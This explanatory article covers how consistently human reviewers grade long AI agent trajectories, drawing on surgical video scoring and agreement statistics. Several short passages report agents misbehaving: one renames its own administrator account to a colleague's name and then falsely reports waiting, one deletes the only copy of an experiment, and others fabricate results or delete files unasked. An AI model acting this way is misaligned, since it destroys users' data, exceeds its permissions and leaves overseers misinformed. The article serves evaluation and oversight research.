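# How reliably human reviewers can grade long AI agent trajectories

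## What reviewers of long recordings are asked to judge

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task using tools, such as a web browser or a terminal. It takes an action, reads the result and decides what to do next. The software around the model records everything the agent reads, writes and does, from the request to the final answer. This record is called a trajectory, and each message, tool call or tool reply in it is a step. Reviewers judge whether the agent did the task, how well it worked and where it went wrong. How much we can trust those grades depends on whether different reviewers reach the same judgement of the same trajectory, and whether that judgement is correct. Researchers have measured this for AI agents only in the last few years. Surgeons, who face a similar problem, began scoring operations on standard forms in the 1990s and later scored them from video.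 Their results fill some of the gaps in the research on agents.

### What a trajectory contains

An agent's closing message is weak evidence of what the agent achieved. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the trajectory as the complete record of one attempt, and the outcome as the state of the environment when the attempt ends. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

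Here is a short invented run, in which a museum manager wants to know about heating costs:

1. The manager asks for the average monthly heating cost in 2025, and whether it stayed under the budget of €4,000 a month.
2. The agent opens the file of heating bills.
3. The file tool returns six rows with the labels "Jan–Feb", "Mar–Apr" and so on, each with an amount.
4. The agent notes that it has six monthly bills and plans to divide their sum by six.
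5. The agent runs a script that contains a misspelled column name.
6. The terminal returns an error.
7. The agent corrects the spelling and runs the script again.
8. The terminal returns a total of €43,200 and an average of €7,200.
9. The agent works out the division a second time, as a check, and gets the same figure.
10. The agent reports that heating cost €7,200 a month, far over budget.

Each bill covers two months, so the true average is €3,600 and the museum was under budget. The agent misreads the bills at step 4, right after seeing the row labels that contradict its reading, and no later step corrects the mistake. The agent also fixes a spelling error and runs a check, which make the run look more careful than it was. A reviewer who starts from the end finds that the total and the arithmetic are both correct.

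Real runs fail in much the same way. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning system that recorded nightly room prices as the price of a two-night stay. The plan went through repeated checks, one of which led to a correction in the food and activities budget, but the wrong lodging figure stayed in the final itinerary. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the trajectory contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The annotator was a language model, Claude, so the percentages are rougher than a careful human count would be.

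Reviewers do not always see the whole trajectory. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in *TraceLab*. Both logs contain the user's messages, the agent's visible output, the tool calls and their results, but they include the model's reasoning only in encrypted form. In the museum run, that could hide step 4, leaving the reviewer to infer the misreading from a script that divides by six.

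### How long the runs are

Most trajectories are short enough to read in full, but a small share are enormous. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, gathered 635,886 sessions of agents working on public software projects, up to the end of September 2026. Sessions with a log averaged 45.6 tool calls. Nearly all of them came from one product, GitHub's Copilot agent, and the average doesn't show how widely session lengths vary. In the 4,265 sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected from 43 developers, the median was 25 tool calls, the mean 101 and the 99th percentile 1,438. A session can hold many separate requests, and a single request took about 11 tool calls on average.

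These counts use different units. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, treat a thought, the action that follows it and the tool's reply as one step. By that definition, the museum run would have four or five steps instead of ten. Zhang and colleagues keep each event as the original system logged it. Their failed runs average 156 steps, and they warn against using average length to compare difficulty across datasets.

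Clock time varies just as widely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code at about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile at over 45 minutes in early January 2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on one day in June 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile ran several agents at once, for a total of about 71 hours of agent work a day, which is more than anyone is likely to read closely.

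The length of a recording is also a poor guide to how much there is to find in it. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to get the location of a code repository from a colleague over the company chat. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Of the agent's 98 actions over 22 minutes, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent, and a reviewer has to find those two. Wang and colleagues also dropped seven logs of more than 200,000 characters from their study because they thought no person or model could read one in a single pass.

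### Why people still read them

Programs and language models can grade far more runs than people can, and Anthropic advises developers to use programs where possible, models where necessary and people sparingly. But people usually write the answer key that an automatic grader needs. Twenty-two master's and doctoral students labelled the trajectories of Zhang and colleagues. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) published 148 trajectories in which human annotators had marked 841 errors. Language models have started to do some of this labelling. For *ReCast* (2026), three language models each picked the step that caused the failure in 1,496 failed runs, and the researchers accepted any answer that at least two models shared. People reviewed the other 384 runs. If this practice spreads, people will label fewer trajectories, and those will presumably be harder than average.

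Rahman and colleagues then used the human labels to test six language models as automatic judges. They asked each model to find the first mistake in each run, and the best of them matched the human label in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. The six included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, so the exact scores will become outdated. Newer models' scores on this test will still depend on the human labels, because a model that picks the right step loses a point if the annotators picked the wrong one.

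People also read trajectories to explain a score, because a failing grade alone doesn't show whether the agent or the grader was at fault. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. A researcher at Anthropic found that the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs and with a less restrictive setup for the agent, the score rose to 95%.

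The remaining reason, and perhaps the one with the most at stake, is to oversee agents in real use. Richards and colleagues point out that a finished code change does not show which files the agent read, or what it did when the tests failed. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still counted as solved. Users are also approving fewer actions one by one. In Anthropic's data, new users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, so they are still paying attention, but more of the checking now has to happen during the run or afterwards, from the log.

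### Four different questions

"Grading a trajectory" can mean at least four things, and reviewers who are good at one of them may be poor at another.

The outcome grade records whether the task succeeded. The museum task failed, and a reviewer who has the bills can establish that without reading steps 2 to 9. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts, working separately, would give the same verdict. Many real tasks don't meet this standard. For example, experts can reasonably disagree about whether a market report is comprehensive.

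When reviewers judge the quality of the work, they give degrees of credit. A customer-support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer, but never issues the refund, has done better than one that fails at once. In the museum run, one reviewer might reward the tidy script and the attempt at a check, while another might give no credit because the answer was confident and wrong. Quality can also be terrible when the outcome grade is a pass, as with the deleted experiment.

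Which steps count as wrong depends heavily on the rules reviewers follow. Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error if it is a decision that changes something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that moment, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. By that rule the misspelled column name is probably not an error, because the fix was one step away. Deshpande and colleagues use a list of error types that includes problems as minor as faulty formatting, and their annotators might well have marked it. Steps 7, 9 and 10 only carry the misreading forward. Such steps are common. In the data of Rahman and colleagues, a wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Reviewers who mark every affected step will therefore produce very different lists from reviewers who mark only new errors, even if they read the recording the same way.

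Reviewers may be asked to identify the step that caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues define this root-cause step as the earliest one that introduced a decisive error which nobody repaired before the end. Under this rule, the root cause is step 4, because the agent repaired step 5 and the later steps only used the bad figure. If one agent gives another a faulty instruction and the second agent follows it, the root cause is the instruction.

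Other datasets mark a different point, so two people can name different steps without either having misread anything. *TraceElephant*, which Zhang and colleagues list, labels the earliest moment at which failure became inevitable. In the museum run that is arguably step 10, since until then the agent could have looked at the row labels again. In *Who&When*, a collection of 184 failed runs, people labeled the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Wang and colleagues looked instead for the earliest deviation that led to the failure, and in 37 of 88 runs the step they found came before the human label.

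Finding the root cause also takes the most reading. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, a median of 48 steps followed the root-cause step, and in 28.4% of runs more than 100 did.

### How surgeons score operations

Surgeons who rate videos of operations have a comparable amount of material to review. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* (Grüter, Van Lieshout and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 55 studies of keyhole surgery and found 41 different scoring tools. In one of those studies, on operations to remove part of the stomach, the best-scored group took 229 minutes and the worst-scored group took 311. Other surgeons are the people best qualified to judge these videos, but treating their own patients limits the time they have for reviewing.

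Many of the tools are global rating scales, which are short forms for scoring general qualities of a performance. The Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS), developed at the University of Toronto in the 1990s, has seven items, including respect for tissue, economy of movement and the flow of the operation. Each item is scored from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 35. The Global Operative Assessment of Laparoscopic Skills (GOALS), used for keyhole surgery, has five items, which are depth perception, coordination of the two hands, efficiency, tissue handling and autonomy. The Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills (GEARS) uses most of the same items for robot-assisted surgery and adds robot control and force sensitivity. Force sensitivity matters because many surgical robots give the surgeon little or no sense of touch.

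Reviewers can use a global scale on almost any operation. Procedure-specific forms divide one type of operation into its key steps and phases, which reviewers score separately, so a form for bowel surgery is of little use for a stomach operation. Grüter and colleagues found 31 studies of procedure-specific forms and 21 of global scales. Six studies used error-based forms, on which the reviewer identifies errors and treats them as a proxy for the quality of the whole operation.

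Of the four questions, the global scales cover how good the work was, and the error-based forms roughly cover which steps were wrong. None of these forms is designed to find the single error behind a bad result. The surgical evidence should therefore apply best to grading quality and much less well to finding a root cause.

### How far the comparison goes

Both kinds of reviewer assess a long recording in which most of what happens is routine, but one mistake, such as a misread label or a cut in the wrong place, may determine the outcome. A form that adds up scores for general qualities is poorly suited to this, because a smooth performance with one disastrous cut can still get a respectable total. In both cases, the people best able to spot the mistake are expensive. An agent's work on a specialised codebase or a scientific analysis needs a reviewer who could have done the work themselves.

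The differences mostly favour the reviewer of trajectories, who can search text in a way that a surgeon can't search a video. Wang and colleagues ran a plain text scan over all 184 *Who&When* logs and found that in 26 of the 58 runs from one system, a content filter had crashed the lead agent, after which the surrounding software issued a final answer that no agent had written. But a search finds only failures that leave a recognisable string, so it would miss the museum's misreading.

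Programs can test some outcomes of an agent's work, for example by running a project's test suite or checking a database for a reservation. The result of surgery, by contrast, may take weeks to appear and depends on the patient's health as well as the surgeon's skill.

In one respect, though, trajectories are harder to review than surgical video. A camera records what the surgeon did, whereas much of a trajectory is the agent's own account of what it did. Rahman and colleagues found runs in which the agent made up a result instead of computing it. Reviewers therefore have to check the agent's statements against the tool outputs, which is slower than reading either alone.

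Finally, an agent can repeat a task from an earlier step, which a surgeon can't do with a patient. In principle, a reviewer who suspects step 4 can correct it, restart the agent from there and see whether the run now succeeds. This takes more than one try because agents vary from run to run. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time. The test also needs an environment that somebody can reset. In the office-chat run, restoring the agent to an earlier step would not have restored the account's old name.

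## How agreement between reviewers is measured

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of trajectories to which two reviewers give the same label. If they reach the same pass or fail verdict on 90 of 100 trajectories, percent agreement is 90%. But some of those matches would have happened even if neither reviewer had read the trajectories. Two people who decide by coin toss agree about half the time, and two people who pass nearly everything agree nearly all the time. Most of the coefficients in use correct for this chance agreement or handle scores with more than two values. None of them measures correctness, since two reviewers who overlook the same error can agree on a wrong verdict.

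### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa suits two reviewers and plain categories such as pass and fail. It compares the agreement they reached with the agreement that chance alone would give them:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement between two reviewers is the product of their pass rates plus the product of their fail rates. Kappa is 1 when the reviewers always match, 0 when they match only as often as chance predicts, and negative when they match less often than chance predicts.

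When two reviewers agree on 90 of 100 trajectories, kappa still depends on how many they pass. If each passes 50, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. If the agent is better and each reviewer passes 85, chance agreement rises to 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, and kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61. If each passes 95, kappa is −0.05.

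Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. The low values are still informative. In the last case, each reviewer failed five runs, with none in common, so someone who wanted to know which runs went wrong would get two different lists. However, kappa depends on the mix of runs as well as on the reviewers, so it is risky to compare kappas from datasets with different pass rates.

The effect is easy to find in work on agents. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) had two annotators separately judge whether computer-use agents had completed their whole task. They agreed on 89.2% of one agent's runs, with a kappa of 0.77, and on 98.6% of another's, with a kappa of only 0.86. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 53% for the first agent and 90% for the second.

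Fleiss' kappa is the usual choice for three or more reviewers. It has the same formula, but observed agreement is the share of reviewer pairs that match, averaged over the recordings. With three reviewers, a unanimous verdict counts as 1 and a two-to-one split counts as one third, because only one of the three pairs matches. In *VABench* (2026), three annotators judged 3,360 episodes in which AI models controlled simulated robot arms. On one criterion, they were unanimous in 97.1% of episodes, and 56.5% of the final labels were positive. Observed agreement is therefore 0.971 + 0.029/3 = 0.981, chance agreement is 0.508, and kappa is 0.96. On another criterion, they were unanimous in 97.4% of episodes, but kappa was only 0.72 because nearly all the labels were positive.

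With few cases, kappa can be near zero or undefined even when reviewers agree almost every time. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight people applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.027. On five others everyone gave the same answer every time, so kappa was undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

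When misconduct by agents is rare, the percentage of runs on which reviewers agree will often overstate how well they detect it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one combination of agent and model deleted files without being asked in 0.5% of its code-writing runs. A reviewer who never looked for these deletions, and so marked every run as free of them, would agree with a perfect reviewer on 99.5% of the runs. Kappa would be 0, which better reflects the reviewer's failure to find any of the deletions.

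Some researchers switch to Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For pass/fail verdicts, the estimate is twice the average pass rate times the average fail rate, so it shrinks as the verdicts become lopsided. On the second criterion in *VABench*, AC1 was 0.98 where Fleiss' kappa was 0.72. In the example of 100 trajectories, AC1 is 0.80 when each reviewer passes 50, 0.87 when each passes 85 and 0.89 when each passes 95. It is highest in the last case, even though the reviewers never agreed on a failure, so it hardly solves the problem.

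The better remedy is to publish the counts. When *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* compared its machine judge with people, each side passed 29 of 245 runs, and 22 of those were the same runs. A reader can work out from these counts that raw agreement was 94%, that kappa was about 0.73, and that each side failed about a quarter of the runs the other passed. Even the pass rate alone lets a reader estimate kappa. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports 88.4% agreement between pairs of annotators and a final success rate of 52.8%, which implies a kappa of roughly 0.77.

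### Scores with more than two values

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike. That is reasonable for pass/fail grades, but on a five-point scale, a 4 and a 5 are much closer than a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa counts each disagreement in proportion to the gap between the scores, or to the square of the gap. It can be used to compare two reviewers, or to compare one reviewer's scores on two occasions, which measures test-retest reliability. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators graded five questions twice and gave the same score 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69.

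The weighting does not remove the base-rate effect. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators graded machine-written summaries of legal reasoning and gave almost everything a 4 or a 5. Their scores for the form of the summaries matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than a point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11. Weighted kappa was 0.91 for their counts of citations, which varied widely.

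Krippendorff's alpha is more general and starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two scores for the same recording. Expected disagreement is the average distance between two scores drawn at random from the whole pool. The analyst chooses a distance that fits the scale: match or no match for categories, the squared difference for numbers, and a rank-based measure for ordered grades. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) points out that this lets alpha distinguish small disagreements from large ones. Alpha also works with any number of reviewers and with missing scores, which is useful for long trajectories because each reviewer usually has time for only some of the runs.

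For numerical scores, such as a total on a global rating scale, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe a score as the sum of an overall mean, the true difference between this recording and the others, the reviewer's strictness or leniency, and noise. The ICC is then a ratio of variances, and it comes in two main versions:

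ICC for agreement = recordings / (recordings + strictness + noise)

ICC for consistency = recordings / (recordings + noise)

The consistency version measures whether the reviewers put the recordings in the same order with the same gaps between them. It doesn't account for strictness, so a reviewer who takes two points off every recording doesn't lower the agreement score.

Two reviewers' scores can correlate perfectly even when the reviewers disagree on every trajectory. For example, if one reviewer gives three trajectories 1, 2 and 3 points out of 5, and a more generous reviewer gives them 3, 4 and 5, the Pearson correlation and the consistency ICC are both 1. The agreement ICC is only 0.33. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with squared differences, is 0 because the average squared difference between two scores for the same trajectory is the same as between two scores picked at random from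 all six. If the pass mark is 3, the first reviewer passes one trajectory and the second passes all three.

Cronbach's alpha, which has nothing to do with Krippendorff's, also comes out at 1. For k reviewers the formula is

Cronbach's alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the reviewers' separate variances / variance of their summed scores)

Statistics calculated only from variances, such as Cronbach's alpha, don't detect when one reviewer scores consistently higher than another, because adding two points to all of one reviewer's scores changes no variance. The Pearson correlation doesn't detect this either, because it measures each score against that reviewer's own mean.

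*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) shows how correlations can hide differences in raters' strictness. Three people rated how well strings of emojis, written by eight language models, captured the emotion in a sentence. The correlations between pairs of raters were about 0.17, which the researchers first read as low but positive agreement. But the raters differed in strictness, with average scores of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31 on a five-point scale. When the researchers used measures that account for this, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.014 and the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for agreement was 0.116. Relying on correlations to measure agreement is a common mistake. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies* reviewed questionnaires for cancer patients in palliative care and found that 18 of 29 studies with continuous scores relied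 on correlations. None of the studies that calculated an ICC stated which version they used.

Consistency is enough if the same reviewers score every run and only the ranking matters. It isn't enough if there is a pass mark, or if different people score different runs, because a run's score then depends partly on who scored it. Liljequist and colleagues advise researchers to calculate both versions. If the two values are close, the reviewers are about equally strict, while a clear gap suggests that some are stricter than others.

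The ICC has its own form of the base-rate effect. If reviewers' noise has a variance of 1, the ICC is 4/(4+1) = 0.80 for recordings whose true quality has a variance of 4, but 1/(1+1) = 0.50 when that variance is 1. A study that mixes recordings of beginners and experts will therefore report higher reliability than the same rating form achieves on recordings of experts alone.

Different coefficients fit the different questions that people ask about a trajectory:

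| Judgement | Form of the score | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome grade | Pass or fail | Cohen's kappa for two reviewers, Fleiss' kappa for more, with the counts |
| Quality, on a single item | A few ordered points | Weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
| Quality, as a total | A number | ICC for agreement |
| Wrong steps | Yes or no for every step | Kappa, with a very low base rate |
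| Root-cause step | A position in the run | Share of exact and near matches |

None of the coefficients works very well for measuring agreement on the root-cause step. In a run of 156 steps, two people guessing at random would rarely pick the same one, so there is little chance agreement to subtract. A kappa would also count two neighbouring steps as complete disagreement. Zhang and colleagues therefore report how often two annotators named the same step and how often their choices were within five steps of each other.

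### One reviewer or a panel

An average of several reviewers' scores is more reliable than a single score, because their individual errors partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If r is the reliability of one reviewer, the reliability of the average of k reviewers is

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.30, the predicted reliability of five reviewers together is 1.5 / 2.2 = 0.68. Reaching 0.80 takes ten reviewers. The first few additional reviewers bring most of the gain. The prediction assumes that reviewers err independently, so it fails if, for example, they have all seen the same machine-written verdict.

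Published figures often describe the average of a panel rather than a single reviewer. In *Deep learning-assisted near-real-time identification of the inferior mesenteric artery and vein*, Gao, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 20 surgeons to watch ten short videos of bowel operations in which software had coloured in the blood vessels, and to score how accurate the colouring looked. The ICC was 0.806 for one surgeon and 0.988 for the average of all 20, as the formula predicts. Both numbers are correct, but only the first applies to a hospital where one surgeon will watch the video. The agreement version of the ICC is written ICC(2,1) for a single reviewer and ICC(2,k) for the average of k reviewers.

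The gap between the reliability of a single reviewer and that of a panel's average matters most when individual reviewers are unreliable. In *Development of a Performance Monitoring Instrument for Rating Explosives Search Dog Performance*, raters scored dogs on 13 qualities, and the researchers set 0.7 as the cutoff for good reliability. The panel's average met the cutoff on 12 qualities, but single raters met it on none, with intraclass correlations from 0.12 to 0.47. The two sets of figures fit the Spearman-Brown formula for a panel of 15, so anyone using the form would need 15 raters per dog to get the panel's reliability.

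Readers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate one reviewer's reliability from the reliability of a group's average. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) asked three annotators to score how closely the output of 20 automated research runs matched the work of human researchers, and reports an ICC(3,3) of 0.72. The second 3 means that this is the reliability of the three annotators' average score. One annotator alone would have a reliability of 0.72 / (3 − 2 × 0.72) = 0.46. If the first 3 follows the usual convention, it marks the consistency version of the ICC, and these figures also leave out differences in how strict the annotators were.

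### Separating the performer, the case and the reviewer

The choice of reviewer is only one reason a score might have come out differently. The agent might have done better on another task, or the task might have suited this agent and not the others. Generalizability theory estimates the variance from each source separately, then uses those estimates to predict how reliable scores would be with a different arrangement of reviewers and tasks.

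Nielsen, Jensen and O'Neill (2015), in *Clinical assessment of transthoracic echocardiography skills*, give a clear illustration. Nine physicians each performed an ultrasound scan of the heart on the same three patients, and two cardiologists scored all 27 scans. That design yields seven components of variance:

- the performer: some physicians scan better than others
- the reviewer: some reviewers are stricter
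- the case: some patients are harder to scan
- performer and reviewer: a reviewer likes one physician's style more than another's
- performer and case: a physician does well on one patient and badly on the next
- reviewer and case: a reviewer is stricter about some patients
- everything else, including random error.

The examiners want to measure only the differences between the physicians. These made up 67% of the variance when the cardiologists gave one overall score, and 89% when they filled in a detailed checklist. With the checklist, the physician-and-reviewer part fell from 10% to 2%, the physician-and-case part from 7% to 2%, and the remainder from 12% to 3%. The 67% and 89% figures are probably a little high because the nine physicians varied so widely in experience, from interns with four hours of training to consultants.

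The next step, a decision study, predicts the reliability of arrangements that nobody has tried. Each source of error shrinks in proportion to the number of times the design averages over it. If c is the number of cases and r the number of reviewers, the coefficient for ranking performers is

G = P / (P + PC/c + PR/r + E/(c × r))

Here P is the variance between performers, PC the performer-and-case part, PR the performer-and-reviewer part, and E the remainder. If the absolute score matters, as it does with a pass mark, the denominator also has to include the variance from reviewers' strictness and cases' difficulty. This is the same choice as between consistency and agreement, and it can make a large difference. In *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018) had crowd workers score the originality of people's ideas. Strictness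 alone accounted for 27% of the variance on one kind of task and 57% on another, and the coefficient for ranking excludes all of this variance.

Equal strictness doesn't guarantee reliable scores, either. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), AI raters of student essays differed less in strictness than human raters. But with two tasks and two raters, the coefficient was 0.71 for the AI raters and 0.81 for the humans, because the AI raters' scores varied more with interactions among the writer, the task and the rater.

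Studies of anaesthesiologists such as *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* (Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2021) are the standard sort of evidence that adding cases can improve reliability more than adding reviewers. In this study, practising anaesthesiologists treated a manikin in staged emergencies. Ten of them handled the same two scenarios, a toxic reaction to a local anaesthetic and a dangerous rise in body temperature. Two trained reviewers scored every video on a nine-point scale for decision-making, communication and similar skills. The variance between physicians was 1.10, but the interaction between physician and case accounted for 2.14, because a physician who did well in one emergency often did badly in the other. The interaction between physician and reviewer accounted for only 0.42, and the remaining variance was 0.81.

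With two scenarios and two reviewers, G is 0.43. Doubling the scenarios raises it to 0.57, but doubling the reviewers raises it only to 0.46. Sinz and colleagues calculate 0.61 for ten scenarios with one reviewer each and 0.76 for 20 scenarios with two. They conclude that extra reviewers would have little effect.

That conclusion is broader than the paper's numbers support, because the second arrangement changes the number of scenarios and the number of reviewers at once. Starting from ten scenarios and one reviewer, the formula gives 0.66 for doubling the scenarios and 0.70 for adding a second reviewer. With ten scenarios, most of the variance in how each physician performs from case to case has already averaged out, and the largest remaining error is the reviewer's personal reaction to each physician.

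The figure of 0.61 assumes that one person scores all ten of a physician's scenarios. If ten different people scored one scenario each, their personal reactions would average out too, and the same variances would give about 0.76. This is as reliable as using 20 scenarios with two reviewers each, and it takes a quarter of the grading.

These figures are rough because they come from ten physicians. Another eight physicians handled the anaesthetic reaction and a hidden haemorrhage, and the same two arrangements gave 0.37 and 0.56. The haemorrhage was much easier to score well on, and differences in difficulty made up 45% of the variance for this group. The coefficient for ranking, G, again leaves out that variance. With two scenarios and two reviewers, G was 0.34, but the version for absolute scores, which includes it, works out at about 0.17.

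Adding more cases improves reliability only when the aim is to judge the performer. When the aim is to judge one particular recording, scores can only be averaged across reviewers. Schlegel, Woermann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity evidence and reliability of a simulated patient feedback instrument*, had ten teachers score six videos of actors giving feedback to nursing students, then score them again three weeks later. The reliability coefficient was 0.63 for one teacher, 0.77 for two and 0.83 for three. Having one teacher score the video twice raised it only to 0.68, because the teachers were fairly consistent with themselves.

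The same distinction applies to AI agents. A company comparing two agents should usually have its reviewers grade more tasks at first. Someone deciding whether a particular run damaged a database needs more people to read that run, since reviewing other runs won't help.

Even in comparisons of AI systems, adding cases eventually stops helping. Sadab and Sakhawat had 290 sentences and only three raters, who disagreed strongly about which models were better. The coefficient for ranking the eight models was 0.34. They calculated that three raters could not reach 0.80 with any number of sentences, because only more raters reduce that kind of disagreement. With 290 sentences, reaching 0.80 would take 27 raters.

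A conventional test, which treated the three raters as the only ones who mattered, found 19 of the 28 differences between pairs of models significant, but a test that treated the raters as a sample from a larger population found none. Dropping one rater changed the winner in two cases out of three, and one model ranged from first place to last.

Reviewers count as a sample if the result is meant to apply to competent reviewers in general. If the same reviewers will do all future scoring, the analyst can treat them as fixed, which gives a higher reliability estimate. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) sets out this rule for ratings by language models, and it also holds for people. In the ultrasound study, the reliability coefficient for one reviewer's overall score of one scan was 0.67 with reviewers treated as a sample and 0.72 with them treated as fixed. For trajectories, it is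 nearly always right to treat reviewers as a sample, because the students who labelled a dataset will not be the people who read an agent's logs at work.

### What "substantial" and "good" are worth

Papers usually add a verbal label to their coefficient to describe the level of agreement. The most common scale for kappa comes from the statisticians Landis and Koch, who labelled 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* notes that Landis and Koch called these divisions arbitrary. Other scales use different cutoffs. McHugh's, which *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* describes, starts "moderate" at 0.60 and "strong" at 0.80. McHugh argues that nobody running a clinical laboratory should be satisfied with 61% agreement and an error rate of about 40%.

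The argument confuses kappa with percent agreement, though its caution is sensible. In the worked example above, a kappa of 0.61 went with 90% raw agreement. The same kappa can also go with 80% agreement, depending on how many runs the reviewers pass, so no single word can accurately describe the agreement in both cases.

The labels for ICC values also vary. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* lists two scales in current use. An ICC of 0.75 is "excellent" on the first, while on the second "good" starts at 0.75 and "excellent" applies only above 0.90. The 0.72 for automated research runs, which its authors called "moderate", would be "good" on the first scale. The estimate of 0.46 for a single annotator is "fair" on the first scale and "poor" on the second.

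*Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool* follows the usual convention for Krippendorff's alpha, in which 0.80 or above is high, 0.67 to 0.79 is moderate and anything lower is poor. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of judgements about AI agents' work, reports an alpha of about 0.78 and describes it as "substantial agreement" and "high reliability", but it is moderate by this convention.

A more useful test is how far a score could be off. The typical error of a single score is the standard deviation of the scores times the square root of (1 − ICC). Suppose surgeons' totals on the 35-point OSATS form have a standard deviation of 5 points and one reviewer's ICC is 0.80, which counts as "good" or "excellent". The typical error is 5 × √0.20 = 2.2 points, so a surgeon who scores 24 could plausibly deserve anything from about 20 to 28. That may be precise enough for tracking a training programme's average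 but much too imprecise for deciding whether one surgeon may operate alone. Liljequist and colleagues also argue that whether an ICC is good enough should depend on what the score is for.

Labels such as "good" also describe a single estimate, which is very uncertain when it comes from few recordings. Gao and colleagues called their single-surgeon ICC of 0.806 "good", but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.49 to 1.00, or from "poor" to "excellent" on their own scale. They attribute the wide interval to having only ten videos. Twenty surgeons were plenty, and adding more would not show how the form would perform on other videos. *Systematic evaluation of Merkel cell carcinoma clinical practice guidelines* called an ICC of 0.83 "good" with an interval from 0.11 to 1.00. *Improving the reliability of measurements* recommends using at least 30 varied recordings and three raters, and judging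 reliability by the interval instead of the estimate.

Estimating kappa precisely takes even more trajectories, because a pass or fail contains less information than a score. As a rough guide, kappa's standard error is the standard error of the raw agreement divided by (1 − chance agreement). For the reviewers who agreed on 90 of 100 trajectories and passed 85 each, that is 0.03 / 0.255, or about 0.12. Their kappa of 0.61 therefore has a 95% interval from about 0.38 to 0.84, which is "fair" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. With 20 trajectories in the same proportions, the interval would start near 0.1 and exceed the maximum of 1. With 400 trajectories, all graded by both reviewers, it would still be 0.49 to 0.72.

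## How well surgeons agree when they rate operations

Surgeons' scores for the same operation match closely in some studies and hardly at all in others. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the reviewers have to score and in how much the operating surgeons vary in skill. Some published figures also describe the reliability of a large panel's average score instead of a single reviewer's score.

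### What the reviews found

In 2023, Grüter and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of keyhole surgery and judged most of the evidence for the scoring tools to be only moderate, partly because reviewers disagreed so much. The studies used between 2 and 1,220 videos each. Of the 52 studies scored by people, 18 list only two reviewers and four list only one, which leaves no second score to compare. Nine studies earned the top rating for evidence, but only one of them got full marks for training its reviewers and analysing how they scored.

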